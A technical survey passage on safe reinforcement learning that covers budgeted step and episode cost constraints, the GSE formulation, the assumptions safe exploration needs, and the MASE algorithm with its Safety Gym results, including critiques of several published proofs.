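Because no single step has a cost above 1, every action passes the step check as long as the remaining budget is at least 1. Suppose ξ = 20, γ = 1 and every unsafe step has a cost of 1. The check doesn't restrict the robot until it has taken 20 unsafe steps. After that, it forbids every unsafe action, but the robot may already be in the middle of a hazard.

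Suppose a rover with a budget of 2 reaches the top of a sandy slope. Once it starts down, it slides for three steps, each with a cost of 1. The first step passes the check because 1 ≤ 2, and the second because 1 ≤ 1. At the third step the budget is 0 and the rover cannot stop, so it violates the constraint despite having passed both earlier checks.

Step limits and an episode limit allow the same policies, but checking one action at a time is not enough to find such a policy. The agent also has to know whether it can complete the episode on the budget it will have left. Castellano and colleagues calculate the smallest budget that makes an action safe, k*(s, a), for problems where each step does either no damage or one unit:

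k*(s, a) = the maximum over possible next states s′ of { d(s, a, s′) + the minimum over a′ of k*(s′, a′) }

Here d is 1 if the transition can do damage and 0 otherwise. The maximum covers the worst possible outcome, and the minimum corresponds to the agent acting as cautiously as possible afterwards. On the sandy slope, k* is 1 for the last step, 2 for the last two and 3 for the whole slide, so a rover with a budget of 2 should not start. The formula depends on which transitions are possible and which can do damage, but not on their exact probabilities. A learner that has never seen a rare transition can still underestimate the budget it needs.

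The rover would not need to look ahead if every state had a zero-cost action. McMahan and Zhu show that an agent can then take any action certain to fit its current budget without getting trapped. A vehicle may have a zero-cost action when parked but not when moving.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) uses a threshold that takes effect earlier, equal to the remaining budget divided by the number of steps left. With a budget of 20 and 1,000 steps, the first threshold is 0.02, and it falls if the agent uses the budget faster than this. Any policy that meets these thresholds also meets the episode limit, but many policies that meet the limit break the thresholds.

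This rule suits costs that vary by degree. If each step's cost is either 0 or 1, the rule forbids every unsafe step until 20 steps remain, and then allows all 20 to be unsafe. Tomashevskiy's cost depends on the distance to other vehicles, and the threshold tightens in dense or changing traffic. Across four simulated driving tasks, filtering a trained policy's actions this way reduced the average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007. The guarantee assumes that some action always meets the current threshold, so it does not cover a vehicle that has no safe action left.

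### Which constraints the GSE problem includes

Wachi and colleagues (2023) state a theorem that three other formulations can be transformed into the GSE problem, meaning that a suitable choice of g and b_h makes the same policies feasible. The formulations are a fixed step threshold, an almost-sure episode limit, and a limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states. The claim holds for the fixed threshold because it is a special case of the GSE problem, and it holds for the episode limit by the budget calculation. It does not hold in general for the limit on expected visits.

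Suppose a rover faces a northern or a southern sand field with equal probability, and can either cross the field or go round it. Crossing means entering one unsafe state. A limit of 0.5 on expected visits to unsafe states allows a policy of crossing only the northern field or only the southern one, but not a policy of crossing whichever field the rover faces. No GSE constraint can express this, because if crossing passes the step check at both fields, a policy that crosses both is feasible. Thresholds that depend on the rover's past don't help, because what it would have done at the other field is not part of that past.

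The proof in the 2023 paper avoids this by letting the cost and the threshold depend on the policy. It defines the cost of every action at step h as the probability that the policy is in an unsafe state at that step. The threshold is the limit minus the policy's expected number of visits to unsafe states so far. In the GSE problem, by contrast, g is a fixed function of state and action. The new cost is also the same for every action, so the agent cannot use it to work out which action is safer.

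The same argument would also place expected-cost CMDPs in general within the GSE problem, since expected visits are one kind of expected cost, but the paper says that these CMDPs lie outside it. The transformation does work when the limit is zero, because if the expected number of visits is zero, the agent enters an unsafe state with probability zero.

The 2024 survey, which shares two authors with the 2023 paper, groups the formulations differently. Wachi and colleagues now say the GSE problem generalises only the two other almost-sure constraints, the episode limit and the fixed step threshold. They group limits on expected visits with limits on expected episode cost in a separate family. The most general member of that family is the expected-step-cost constraint, E[g(s_h, a_h)] ≤ b_h for every h.

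This corrects the claim about the GSE problem, but the survey's proof for the new family has a similar weakness. It converts a limit on expected episode cost by setting each step's threshold to the expected remaining budget, which again depends on the policy. Suppose an agent takes a risky action with probability p_1 at the first step and p_2 at the second, at a cost of 1 each time. An episode limit of 1 requires p_1 + p_2 ≤ 1, but step thresholds fixed in advance can only cap p_1 and p_2 separately. Caps of 0.5 exclude p_1 = 1, p_2 = 0, which is permissible, while caps of 1 allow p_1 = p_2 = 1, which exceeds the limit.

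Adding the running total of costs to the state, much as Sauté RL does, fixes the result. The new step cost is the total so far, including the current action, divided by H to keep it between 0 and 1, and the threshold is ξ/H at every step. At the last step, the expected value of this cost is the expected episode cost divided by H, so the two constraints allow the same policies. But the survey recommends step constraints because they are easier to handle than cumulative ones, and much of that advantage disappears when the step cost is a running total.

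The GSE problem's variable thresholds add less generality than they first appear to, because a similar change to the state can replace them with a fixed threshold. Castellano and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state and define a signal that is 1 if the agent exceeds the budget and 0 otherwise. Their almost-sure limit on each episode then becomes a fixed threshold at each step, which requires the signal to always be 0. Variable thresholds are still convenient for limits imposed from outside, such as speed limits, because the agent can be given each new value without a model of how the limits change.

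### Expected cost, risk and later work

The two sand fields also show why Wachi and colleagues leave expected-cost, chance and CVaR constraints outside the GSE problem. Whether a policy meets those constraints depends on how often the agent takes a risk across all the situations it might face, while the GSE problem constrains each action in the situation where the agent takes it.

Budgets can still help with expected costs, but the agent has to update them differently. Subtracting each cost from the budget works when everything is deterministic but can fail when outcomes are random. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) let an agent take an action only if its expected cost plus the lowest expected cost afterwards fits the remaining budget.

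For example, suppose the limit on expected cost is 0.5 and γ = 1. An action with zero cost leads with equal probability to state A, where the agent must incur a cost of 1, or state B, where it can choose any cost from 0 to 1. The action is acceptable because the lowest expected future cost is 0.5, which is within the limit. The agent still has a budget of 0.5 when it reaches either state. It must exceed this budget in A and can incur a cost of up to 0.5 in B, so the expected cost could be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which breaks the limit.

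Brahmanage and Kumar instead set the new budget to the lowest expected cost from the new state, plus any slack left over from the previous step. This gives a budget of 1 in A and 0 in B, for an average of exactly 0.5. They prove that every policy within these budgets meets the expected-cost limit, although the rule may exclude some policies that also meet it. In a small grid world, their method matched the best possible policy when movements were deterministic and earned slightly less reward when they were noisy.

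By 2024, few algorithms addressed the GSE problem itself. The survey's table of representative methods lists 23 for limits on expected episode cost and two for the GSE problem, MASE and LSVI-NEW, both with safety guarantees during training. Later researchers have often worked with budgets directly. Brahmanage and Kumar start from the expected-cost CMDP, as does Tomashevskiy, although the resulting step constraint has the same form as the GSE problem's. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) extends state augmentation to tasks with no final step.

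## What an agent must know before it can explore safely

Suppose a rover comes to two tracks that look the same, but one is firm and the other leads into quicksand. If the rover must never enter quicksand, it cannot find out which track is which, because the only test is to drive down one of them. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) discusses an extreme version, the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one action brings unlimited reward and the other unlimited loss. The agent can only guess, so any guarantee needs a further assumption. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) similarly states that nobody can certify any policy as safe without some assumption about the environment.

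The usual assumptions concern where the agent starts, whether it can return there, how costs vary between similar actions, how accurately the agent can estimate those costs, and how much room the threshold leaves. Removing any one of these assumptions can make safe learning impossible, although some can replace others.

### A safe place to start

A rover that lands in the middle of a field of loose sand has no safe first move, because every move crosses sand. Even when a safe action exists, the agent has to know which one it is. If only one action in ten is safe, an agent that chooses its first action at random will break the constraint nine times out of ten.

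The least demanding remedy is a safe seed, a set of states the designer knows to be safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, which presents the SafeMDP algorithm, also requires that the agent can travel between any two states in the seed without leaving it. A single state is enough if some action keeps the agent there. For example, a rover can stand still on its landing pad. A safe seed is realistic for many ground robots because engineers can choose and inspect the starting area.

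An aeroplane in flight cannot stand still, so it needs a safe policy instead. Vignola and colleagues suggest obtaining one from a simulator or from recorded data, as does *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026). The policy has to be safe in every environment that differs from the simulator by no more than a known amount. If a simulated car stops in 20 metres and the real one may need up to 50% more, a policy that brakes 30 metres before an obstacle is safe in both. The designer has to know how wrong the simulator can be, which may be no easier than writing a safe policy by hand. If the allowance for error is too large, there may be no policy that is safe in all the possible environments.

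Wachi and colleagues assume an emergency stop that returns the agent from any state to its starting state. This gives the agent a safe option everywhere, but Wendl and colleagues call the assumption restrictive because it effectively means being able to "stop time" in any state. A human mentor who steps in when asked can serve the same purpose, though Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system can have one.

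### A way back

Suppose a car is 20 metres from a wall and travelling towards it at 20 metres per second. If its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres to stop, so a crash is already unavoidable even though the car has not hit anything yet. As with the rover on the sandy slope, checking one step at a time gives no warning, so the agent must know before it enters a state that it can continue safely from there.

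SafeMDP adds a state to its safe set only if the state meets three conditions:

1. **Safety:** the agent can infer from earlier measurements that the state satisfies the threshold.
2. **Reachability:** a single action leads to it from the current safe set.
3. **Returnability:** a path leads from it back to the current safe set, passing only through states that also satisfy the threshold.

To check returnability, the algorithm starts with the current safe set and adds every state that meets the safety condition and has an action leading into the set. It repeats this until no states are left to add.

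Suppose a rover knows that its lander and a nearby plateau are safe. The plateau's edge drops to a flat, firm crater floor, but every way out of the crater crosses loose sand. The crater floor is safe and reachable but not returnable, so SafeMDP keeps the rover out. Moldovan and Abbeel compare such cases to skiing into a valley that has no lift.

Yang and colleagues use a weaker condition than returnability. Their feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which every state satisfies the constraint and every action leads to another state in the zone. This prevents violations but, unlike returnability, does not prevent traps. If the rover can park on the crater floor indefinitely, the crater can belong to a feasible zone, and the rover would never break the constraint there but would never explore anything else.

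Before an agent goes to a state, it must know how to get back, not just that a way back exists. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexamples, two models of the environment are equally likely, and the agent can get home from a certain state in both, but by a different route in each. Going to that state is unsafe because the agent doesn't know which model is true, and so doesn't know which route to take.

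The agent therefore needs to know something about where its actions lead. SafeMDP and *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) both assume that it knows this exactly. That is reasonable for a rover moving between squares on a map, but less so for a robot arm lifting an unfamiliar load. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) requires only a list of the possible next states, without their probabilities. Without that list, an untried action could lead anywhere, including to an unsafe state, so according to the paper no safe algorithm can achieve sublinear regret. Regret is the return lost during learning compared with always following the best safe policy, and it is sublinear if the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

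Resets can replace returnability in some tasks. If an operator carries the rover home after every episode, getting stuck in a crater wastes only the rest of that episode. But resets don't help the car approaching the wall, which needs an emergency stop that works at any moment.

### Regularity

Suppose a rover has measured a cost of 0 at a thousand places. If the costs of different places can be unrelated, the next place could still have a cost of 1, and no amount of data from the first thousand would reveal it. The rover could therefore never safely leave its seed, the set of places known to be safe at the start.

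Yang and colleagues make the same argument about the environment's dynamics. The agent can collect data only inside its feasible zone, and the zone can grow only if those data rule out some possible outcomes of actions outside it. They conclude that the environment must be continuous in some way, but their argument requires only some rule that connects tried actions to untried ones. Continuity is the most common choice.

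A function is Lipschitz continuous if its value changes by at most L per unit of distance:

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Suppose a rover must keep its cost at or below a threshold of 0.4, and it assumes that the cost changes by at most L = 0.05 per metre. It measures a cost of 0.1 with an error of at most 0.05. The true cost there is at most 0.15, so every place within 5 metres must be within the threshold. The rover can drive 5 metres, measure again and extend the safe area from there. If the true L is 0.1, however, the cost 5 metres away could be as high as 0.65.

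A generalised linear model assumes that the cost depends on a weighted sum of known features:

g(s, a) = f(φ(s, a) · θ)

The designer chooses the features φ and the link function f, and the agent learns the weights θ, which are separate from the policy's parameters. If the features are the softness and slope of the ground, a rover that has learned both weights can predict the cost of a hill it has never been near. With only a Lipschitz constant, it could not predict the cost that far away. But if the cost also depends on moisture and the designer left moisture out, the predictions can be wrong everywhere.

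The third common assumption is a bound on the kernel norm. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two points are, for example 1 if they are identical and nearly 0 if they are far apart. Adding scaled copies of the kernel centred on different points produces a family of functions

g(x) = α_1 k(x, x_1) + α_2 k(x, x_2) + …

The kernel norm ‖g‖_k is the square root of the sum of α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j) over all pairs i and j, and it is large for functions that take large values or change quickly. A single copy of the kernel with a height of 0.1 has a norm of 0.1. A function that equals 0.1 at one point and −0.1 at another, where the two points have a similarity of 0.9, is the sum of two copies with weights 1 and −1. Its norm is √(1 + 1 − 1.8), or about 0.45.

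A bound B on the norm therefore limits how much the cost can change between similar points. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses this property in place of a separate Lipschitz constant. With B = 1, the cost can differ by at most about 0.45 between points with a similarity of 0.9, and by at most about 0.14 when the similarity is 0.99.

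The kernel norm is convenient for proofs, but hardly anyone knows its value in practice. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* and found none that turns realistic knowledge about a system into a numerical upper bound. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about typical engineering knowledge. Guessing a high bound B can make the agent so cautious that it stops exploring. Vignola and colleagues apply the bound to the difference between a simulator and reality, so a better simulator allows a smaller B, but they still assume that the designer knows B.

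Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm from data instead. Their algorithm generates random functions that fit the measurements so far, calculates their norms, and picks a value near the top of the range. By their formula, 38 functions are enough for 90 percent confidence that the estimate has at least a 90 percent probability of being high enough. However, the proof assumes that the true cost function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. A user who cannot guess the norm probably cannot check this assumption either.

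Fiedler and colleagues prefer to base safety on a Lipschitz constant and a bound on the measurement error, as in the 5-metre example. Engineers often have some idea of how quickly a quantity can change and how inaccurate a sensor is. If both bounds are correct, the guarantee holds with certainty, as the GSE problem requires, whereas guarantees based on statistical error bars hold only with high probability.

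Some costs are not continuous. In Safety Gym the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists. A designer can avoid this by using a cost that rises gradually as the robot approaches the hazard, provided the robot can measure that cost.

Even with continuity and a safe option, an agent may have nothing to learn from. Liaw and Plaut consider an agent that can abstain, for a reward of zero, or follow an existing policy that works well in familiar situations. Abstaining reveals nothing about how well the policy would have done. If every situation is very far from the familiar ones, the policy could be slightly beneficial in all of them or disastrous in all of them. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in this case. The agent needs to encounter some situations close enough to the familiar ones.

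### Error bars around the estimated cost

Suppose an untried slope has a cost of either 0 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average is 0.3, which is below a threshold of 0.4, but an agent that relies on the average will break the constraint half the time. Moldovan and Abbeel show that averaging causes the same problem with dynamics. If a rover's way out of a crater works either always or never, with equal probability, each attempt succeeds half the time in the average model. The rover therefore expects to get out eventually if it keeps trying, but there is an even chance that it is stuck for good.

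The agent therefore needs an uncertainty quantifier Γ as well as an estimate μ of the cost. Wachi and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|g(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ Γ(s, a) for every state s and action a.

The agent may take an action if the upper bound μ + Γ is at most b_h. For the slope above, an error bar of Γ = 0.3 gives an upper bound of 0.6, which exceeds b_h, so the agent may not take the action.

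The error bars must all hold at the same time. If each of 100 independent error bars is correct with probability 0.99, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is wrong. The agent also tends to choose actions with low estimated costs, including those whose costs it has underestimated.

For a generalised linear model, Wachi and colleagues use

Γ(s, a) = C_g × √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ )

where φ is the feature vector of the action and Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over past actions. The square root is a weighted length of the feature vector. It is small if the agent has often tried actions with similar features, and large if the action combines features in a new way.

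Suppose the features are softness and slope, and the rover has driven 99 times over soft, flat ground with features (1, 0). Then Λ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The weighted length is 0.1 for another soft, flat place but 1 for a firm slope with features (0, 1), so the error bar for the slope is ten times as wide. The factor C_g grows with the number of features and the confidence required. It also contains an unspecified constant, so the result shows how the error bar scales but not how wide it should be on a real robot.

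The other form uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of an unknown function at each point together with a standard deviation σ_n. After n measurements the error bar is

Γ(s, a) = [ B + 4ω √(ν_n + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ] × σ_n(s, a)

where B is the bound on the kernel norm, ω is the size of the measurement noise and ν_n measures the most information that n measurements could provide. The standard deviation is small near past measurements and large far from them. The factor in front widens the error bar to cover rougher functions, noisier measurements and higher confidence.

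The formula printed in Wachi and colleagues' theorem is the square of this one, because it uses the square of the factor and defines σ_n as the variance. This is probably a slip in notation, but implementing it literally would reduce an error bar of 0.3 to 0.09.

Suppose that B = 1, ω = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and the agent has made one measurement. The factor is then about 2.1.

| Similarity to the measured point | Standard deviation | Error bar |
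|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same point) | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.84 |

Since costs lie between 0 and 1, a single measurement gives almost no information about a point with a similarity of 0.9. The agent has to expand its safe area in small steps or take many measurements.

Murali and colleagues avoid the kernel norm by estimating each state's cost as a weighted average of measurements within a distance λ. Their error bar is Lλ plus a noise term that shrinks as measurements accumulate, or infinite if there are no measurements within that distance. Lλ allows for the difference in cost between nearby states, and more data cannot reduce it. With L = 0.05 per metre and λ = 2 metres, the error bar never falls below 0.1. A smaller λ lowers this minimum but leaves fewer measurements to average.

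### A safety margin

Suppose an action's estimated cost is 0.3, its error bar is 0.15 and the threshold is 0.4. The true cost is also 0.3, so the action is safe, but the agent knows only that the cost is at most 0.45 and must not take it. Once more data from permitted actions with similar features shrinks the error bar to 0.05, the upper bound falls to 0.35 and the agent may take the action. If the error bar is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of relevant measurements, this takes about nine times as much data.

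If the true cost were exactly 0.4, more data might never help, because even with an accurate estimate, any error bar above zero would push the upper bound over the threshold. The agent could take the action only if it underestimated the cost by at least the width of the error bar.

The safety margin ζ rules this case out by requiring the true cost to be at most b_h − ζ. If the true cost lies within the error bars, the estimate μ exceeds it by at most Γ, so the upper bound μ + Γ exceeds the true cost by at most 2Γ. The agent will therefore recognise the action as safe once Γ ≤ ζ/2. In the example the margin is 0.1, so an error bar of 0.05 is always small enough. With Murali and colleagues' floor of 0.1 on the error bar, the margin would have to be at least 0.2 for the same guarantee.

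Wachi and colleagues assume that the optimal policy satisfies the constraint with a margin of ζ. They describe this assumption as mild and similar to Slater's condition, but Slater's condition only requires some policy to satisfy the constraint strictly. If a car gets more reward for driving faster, its best permissible speed is exactly the speed limit, so the optimal policy has no margin. The assumption is more plausible when the agent has only a few actions. Otherwise the designer can aim for the best policy that keeps a margin of ζ, giving up some reward.

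Meeting a limit on expected cost takes more data as the margin ζ shrinks, just as Lu and Yi found for chance constraints. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves that the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy that strictly meets the limit again grows as 1/ζ². *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) shows that no algorithm learning from a fixed set of recorded data can guarantee zero violations without a margin.

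When the constraint limits expected cost, a safe policy with a known margin below the limit can replace regularity. Suppose the limit is 0.2, the safe policy costs 0.1 and the agent wants to try a new policy whose cost it knows only to be at most 1. If it runs the new policy in one randomly chosen episode out of nine and the safe policy in the rest, the expected cost is at most 8/9 × 0.1 + 1/9 × 1 = 0.2. The agent can test any such policy this way without inferring the cost of untried actions from tried ones. If the safe policy costs 0.19, however, the agent can run the new policy in only one episode out of 81. According to *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024), no algorithm can combine safety in every episode with sublinear regret without further assumptions such as a known safe policy, even in simple problems with a single repeated choice.

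Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, reduce the cost of starting with a small margin. Let d be the margin of the known policy and ρ the largest margin that any policy has. Their algorithm first uses the known policy to search safely for one with a margin of at least ρ/2, and then relies on the new policy for the rest of training. Over T episodes, the regret is of order

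√T/ρ + 1/(dρ)

compared with √T/d for an algorithm that keeps using the original policy. With a million episodes, d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, these come to about 2,200 and 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no safe algorithm can improve on the way their bound depends on T, d and ρ.

This kind of mixing cannot solve the GSE problem, which does not allow even an occasional unsafe episode.

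## MASE, an algorithm for the generalised problem

Wachi and colleagues proposed both the GSE problem and an algorithm for it, MASE ("meta-algorithm for safe exploration"). MASE takes an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm that doesn't account for safety and adds a check on every action, plus an emergency stop for states where no action passes. It is a meta-algorithm because the designer chooses both the reinforcement-learning algorithm and the method for calculating error bars.

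### One episode, step by step

Before each action, the agent compares the upper bound μ + Γ on the safety cost with the current threshold. The actions that pass form the certified set

A_h⁺ = { a : min(1, μ(s_h, a) + Γ(s_h, a)) ≤ b_h }.

No cost exceeds 1, so the formula caps the upper bound at 1, and a threshold of 1 or more certifies every action. An episode then runs as follows:

1. The agent takes an action from the certified set and observes the reward, the safety cost and the next state.
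2. It updates the threshold and works out the certified set for the new state.
3. If that set contains any actions, the agent stores the last step with its ordinary reward and continues.
4. If the set is empty, the agent makes an emergency stop, which ends the episode and takes it back to the starting state. It stores the last step with a penalty of −c / min_a Γ(s_(h+1), a) in place of the reward, where c is a positive constant.
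5. After the episode, the learner improves the policy using the stored steps. The agent then recalculates the error bars from its new measurements, and the stored penalties from the new error bars.

Suppose a rover has a fixed threshold of 0.4 and c = 1. It drives east because the upper bound for that action is 0.35, but arrives on a ridge where every action has an upper bound above 0.4, so it stops. The narrowest error bar on the ridge is 0.25, so the rover replaces its reward for driving east with −1/0.25 = −4. The penalty falls on driving east because that action took the rover to the ridge. If measurements from similar ridges later shrink the narrowest error bar to 0.05 and every upper bound is still above 0.4, the stored penalty grows to −20. If an action's upper bound drops below 0.4, the stop was unnecessary and the penalty no longer applies.

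The penalty depends on Γ because, when the error bars are wide, the agent often stops even though a safe action exists. A large penalty would then discourage it from taking good routes. Once the error bars are narrow, a stop is better evidence that no safe action exists, so the penalty can be larger.

The minimum in the formula is a questionable way to measure this. Suppose one action on the ridge has an estimated cost of 0.9 with an error bar of 0.01, and another has an estimated cost of 0.3 with an error bar of 0.5. Neither passes, and the penalty is 100c, as if the ridge were known to be a dead end. But only the first estimate is precise, and the second action may well be safe.

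In their Safety Gym experiments, Wachi and colleagues trained the agent with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. TRPO learns from the latest batch of episodes and then discards it, so recalculating old penalties makes little difference. Recalculation matters more for learners that reuse old experience.

A policy-gradient learner also has to account for the excluded actions. If the policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the third is not certified, the agent can rescale the other two probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375 and use these in the gradient formula. The Safety Gym robots have continuous controls, so there is no short list of probabilities to rescale, and even checking whether any action is certified requires a search.

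### Shielding

Wachi and colleagues describe MASE as a variant of shielding, in which a separate program blocks an agent's unsafe actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute the shield before training from a formal safety rule and a rough model of the environment. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, much as MASE does. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe.

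Shields check safety further ahead than MASE does. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a water tank must stay below 100 litres. The open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and the controller must keep each valve setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres before the controller can close it, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

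MASE's check would allow the controller to open the valve at 97 litres, because the level can reach only 99 after one second. The valve then has to stay open, and the level could reach 101 a second later. With no certified action left, MASE would make an emergency stop. It learns from the penalty to avoid such situations in future episodes, but only after it has got into them.

The shield avoids them from the start by treating the problem as a game against the environment. It works out the states from which the controller can stay safe whatever the environment does, and allows only actions certain to lead to another such state. At least one such action is always available, so the controller never needs an emergency stop. However, the guarantee fails if the model omits something the environment can do, such as the valve letting in 3 litres per second. MASE needs no model of where actions lead,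 but it does need the emergency stop.

Designers still compute some shields in advance. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically from small grid environments, computes the shield once, and trains with a version of PPO that excludes forbidden actions. Other methods learn the model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) guarantees safety only with high probability, because both its measurements and its learned model are uncertain.

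Shielding also requires a rule for how the learner is trained on a blocked action. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either punishing the proposed action or giving it the reward earned by its replacement. Either way, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. *RECREG* (2026), which uses a learned backup policy, warns that without a corrective signal the learner may get stuck proposing unsafe actions that promise high reward. MASE's penalty is such a signal, although it applies to the certified action that led to the dead end.

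### Ending the episode after a violation

A simpler approach is to let the agent break the constraint, and end the episode when it does. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) do this in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, and give the agent a fixed, low final reward. They prove that in deterministic environments, if this reward is low enough, the best policy with early termination is also the best feasible policy for the original problem.

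Early termination can speed up learning because the agent doesn't have to find its way around unsafe states. But an agent that keeps hitting the limit sees little beyond its starting area, a problem Sun and colleagues call limited state visitation. They add a recurrent neural network that summarises the agent's recent steps to help the policy cope with unfamiliar states. In the harder of two lava mazes, their method succeeded in eight of ten attempts. PPO with an adjustable penalty succeeded once, and Achiam and colleagues' Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) never did.

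Ending an episode when the agent violates the constraint is one step too late for safe exploration. An agent that ends 1,000 training episodes this way has broken the constraint 1,000 times. MASE ends the episode before the violation, but it also stops in some states where there was no danger.

### The safety theorem

If the error bars contain the true cost everywhere, every certified action is safe. In states with no certified action, the agent uses the emergency stop. Wachi and colleagues conclude that MASE satisfies the constraint throughout training with probability at least 1 − δ. The GSE problem requires probability one, so MASE does not quite solve it.

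With δ = 0.01, there is at least a 99 percent chance that training contains no violations. In the remaining cases, an error bar is wrong somewhere, and the theorem does not limit how many violations follow. The error bars change after every episode, so every version has to be correct. Wachi and colleagues' theorem for Gaussian processes covers all the versions.

An agent can satisfy the safety theorem without learning anything. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and every error bar starts at 1. The agent can't certify any action in the starting state, so it can only stop. It collects no measurements, so its error bars never shrink. MASE's stated assumptions do not include a safe seed, so the designer has to supply some initial data or an action already known to be safe.

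### When MASE finds the best policy

The learner's unconstrained problem provably has the same optimal policy as the GSE problem if c is large enough and Γ ≤ ζ/2 for every state and action, where ζ is the safety margin. With error bars this narrow, the agent certifies as safe every action the optimal policy would take.

The condition is hard to meet because it includes places the agent never visits. Under the Gaussian-process formula with B = 1, the error bar at a point unrelated to any measurement is at least 1. If a crater is unlike anything the rover has measured, the condition fails there no matter how much the rover learns about the plateau. The proof also requires narrow error bars at dead ends, because narrow error bars make the penalty large. If the narrowest error bar at a dead end is ten times the limit, the penalty is a tenth of the intended size.

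For generalised linear models, Wachi and colleagues also bound the regret, but only after an initial period of t* episodes. Over the remaining T − t* episodes the regret is at most of order

H √( d³ (T − t*) )

up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero. Nothing limits the loss during the first t* episodes, when the agent may stop early again and again.

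The initial period ends when the agent has enough data on every combination of features for Γ ≤ ζ/2 to hold. If the rover drives only on soft, flat ground and never measures a firm slope, the period never ends. The theorem's formula for t* depends on how well the agent's data cover the least-explored combination. If that coverage is zero, no number of episodes satisfies the formula.

The proof also appears to underestimate how long the period lasts. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix Λ, which measures the amount of data on the least-explored combination of features. The error bar can be as large as C_g/√λ, but the proof uses C_g/λ. With C_g = 2 and ζ = 0.1, the error bar must be at most 0.05. Under the proof's bound, λ = 40 is enough, but the error bar could still be 0.32. Guaranteeing 0.05 requires λ to be at least 1,600. Halving the safety margin quadruples the amount of data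 needed, rather than doubling it as the published condition implies.

### How large the penalty has to be

The equivalence proof requires a penalty so large that a single stop outweighs all the reward an agent could earn in an episode. With rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is

V_max = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(H−1) = (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ).

The penalty for a stop near the end of the episode is discounted by a factor of about γ^H, so it must exceed V_max/γ^H. For γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, V_max is about 100 and γ^H is about 0.000043, so the penalty must exceed about 2.3 million. For 100 steps, the threshold is only about 173.

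Wachi and colleagues list a penalty of −1 for emergency stops in their Safety Gym experiments, with γ = 0.99. If this is the value of c and the agent still divides by the error bar, the penalty would reach 2.3 million only if the error bar were about 0.0000004. The equivalence theorem therefore doesn't apply to these experiments. A penalty in the millions might not have worked in practice, because Sootla and colleagues ran into numerical problems at 10,000.

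When outcomes are random, even a penalty of 2.3 million is not enough. The proof relies on one stop making a policy's value negative, which is true of a single episode but not of an average over many. Suppose a cautious policy always returns 50. A bolder one returns 90 in nine episodes out of ten, and in the tenth earns the same reward but reaches a dead end just before the finish. The discounted penalty is about −100, which brings the return for that episode to about −10. The bolder policy therefore averages about 80, and the learner selects it even though it violates the constraint in the GSE problem.

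A larger penalty would reverse the preference in this example, but for any finite penalty, the bolder policy will still be preferred if the probability of a dead end is small enough. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting their proof to deterministic environments, while Sootla and colleagues prove equivalence only in the limit as the penalty goes to infinity. MASE is still safe because the agent stops at every dead end, but emergency stops can remain part of the learned behaviour indefinitely.

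### The Safety Gym experiments

Wachi and colleagues tested MASE with the Point and Car robots on the first-level goal task (PointGoal1 and CarGoal1). They limited the discounted safety cost of each episode to 20 and converted this limit into a threshold for each step, using the remaining budget. They kept the obstacles in fixed positions, as Sootla and colleagues had done, so that a safe solution always existed. They ran each algorithm with five random seeds.

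The comparison included TRPO, which does not account for safety, and CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, which limit the average cost. TRPO-Lagrangian does this by adding an adjustable penalty for costs. All three repeatedly exceeded the limit, even after their policies had settled. This is not surprising for CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, since they are not designed to keep every episode within a limit. Sauté RL was much safer but still exceeded the limit in some episodes. MASE never exceeded it, and learned a good policy from less data than Sauté RL.

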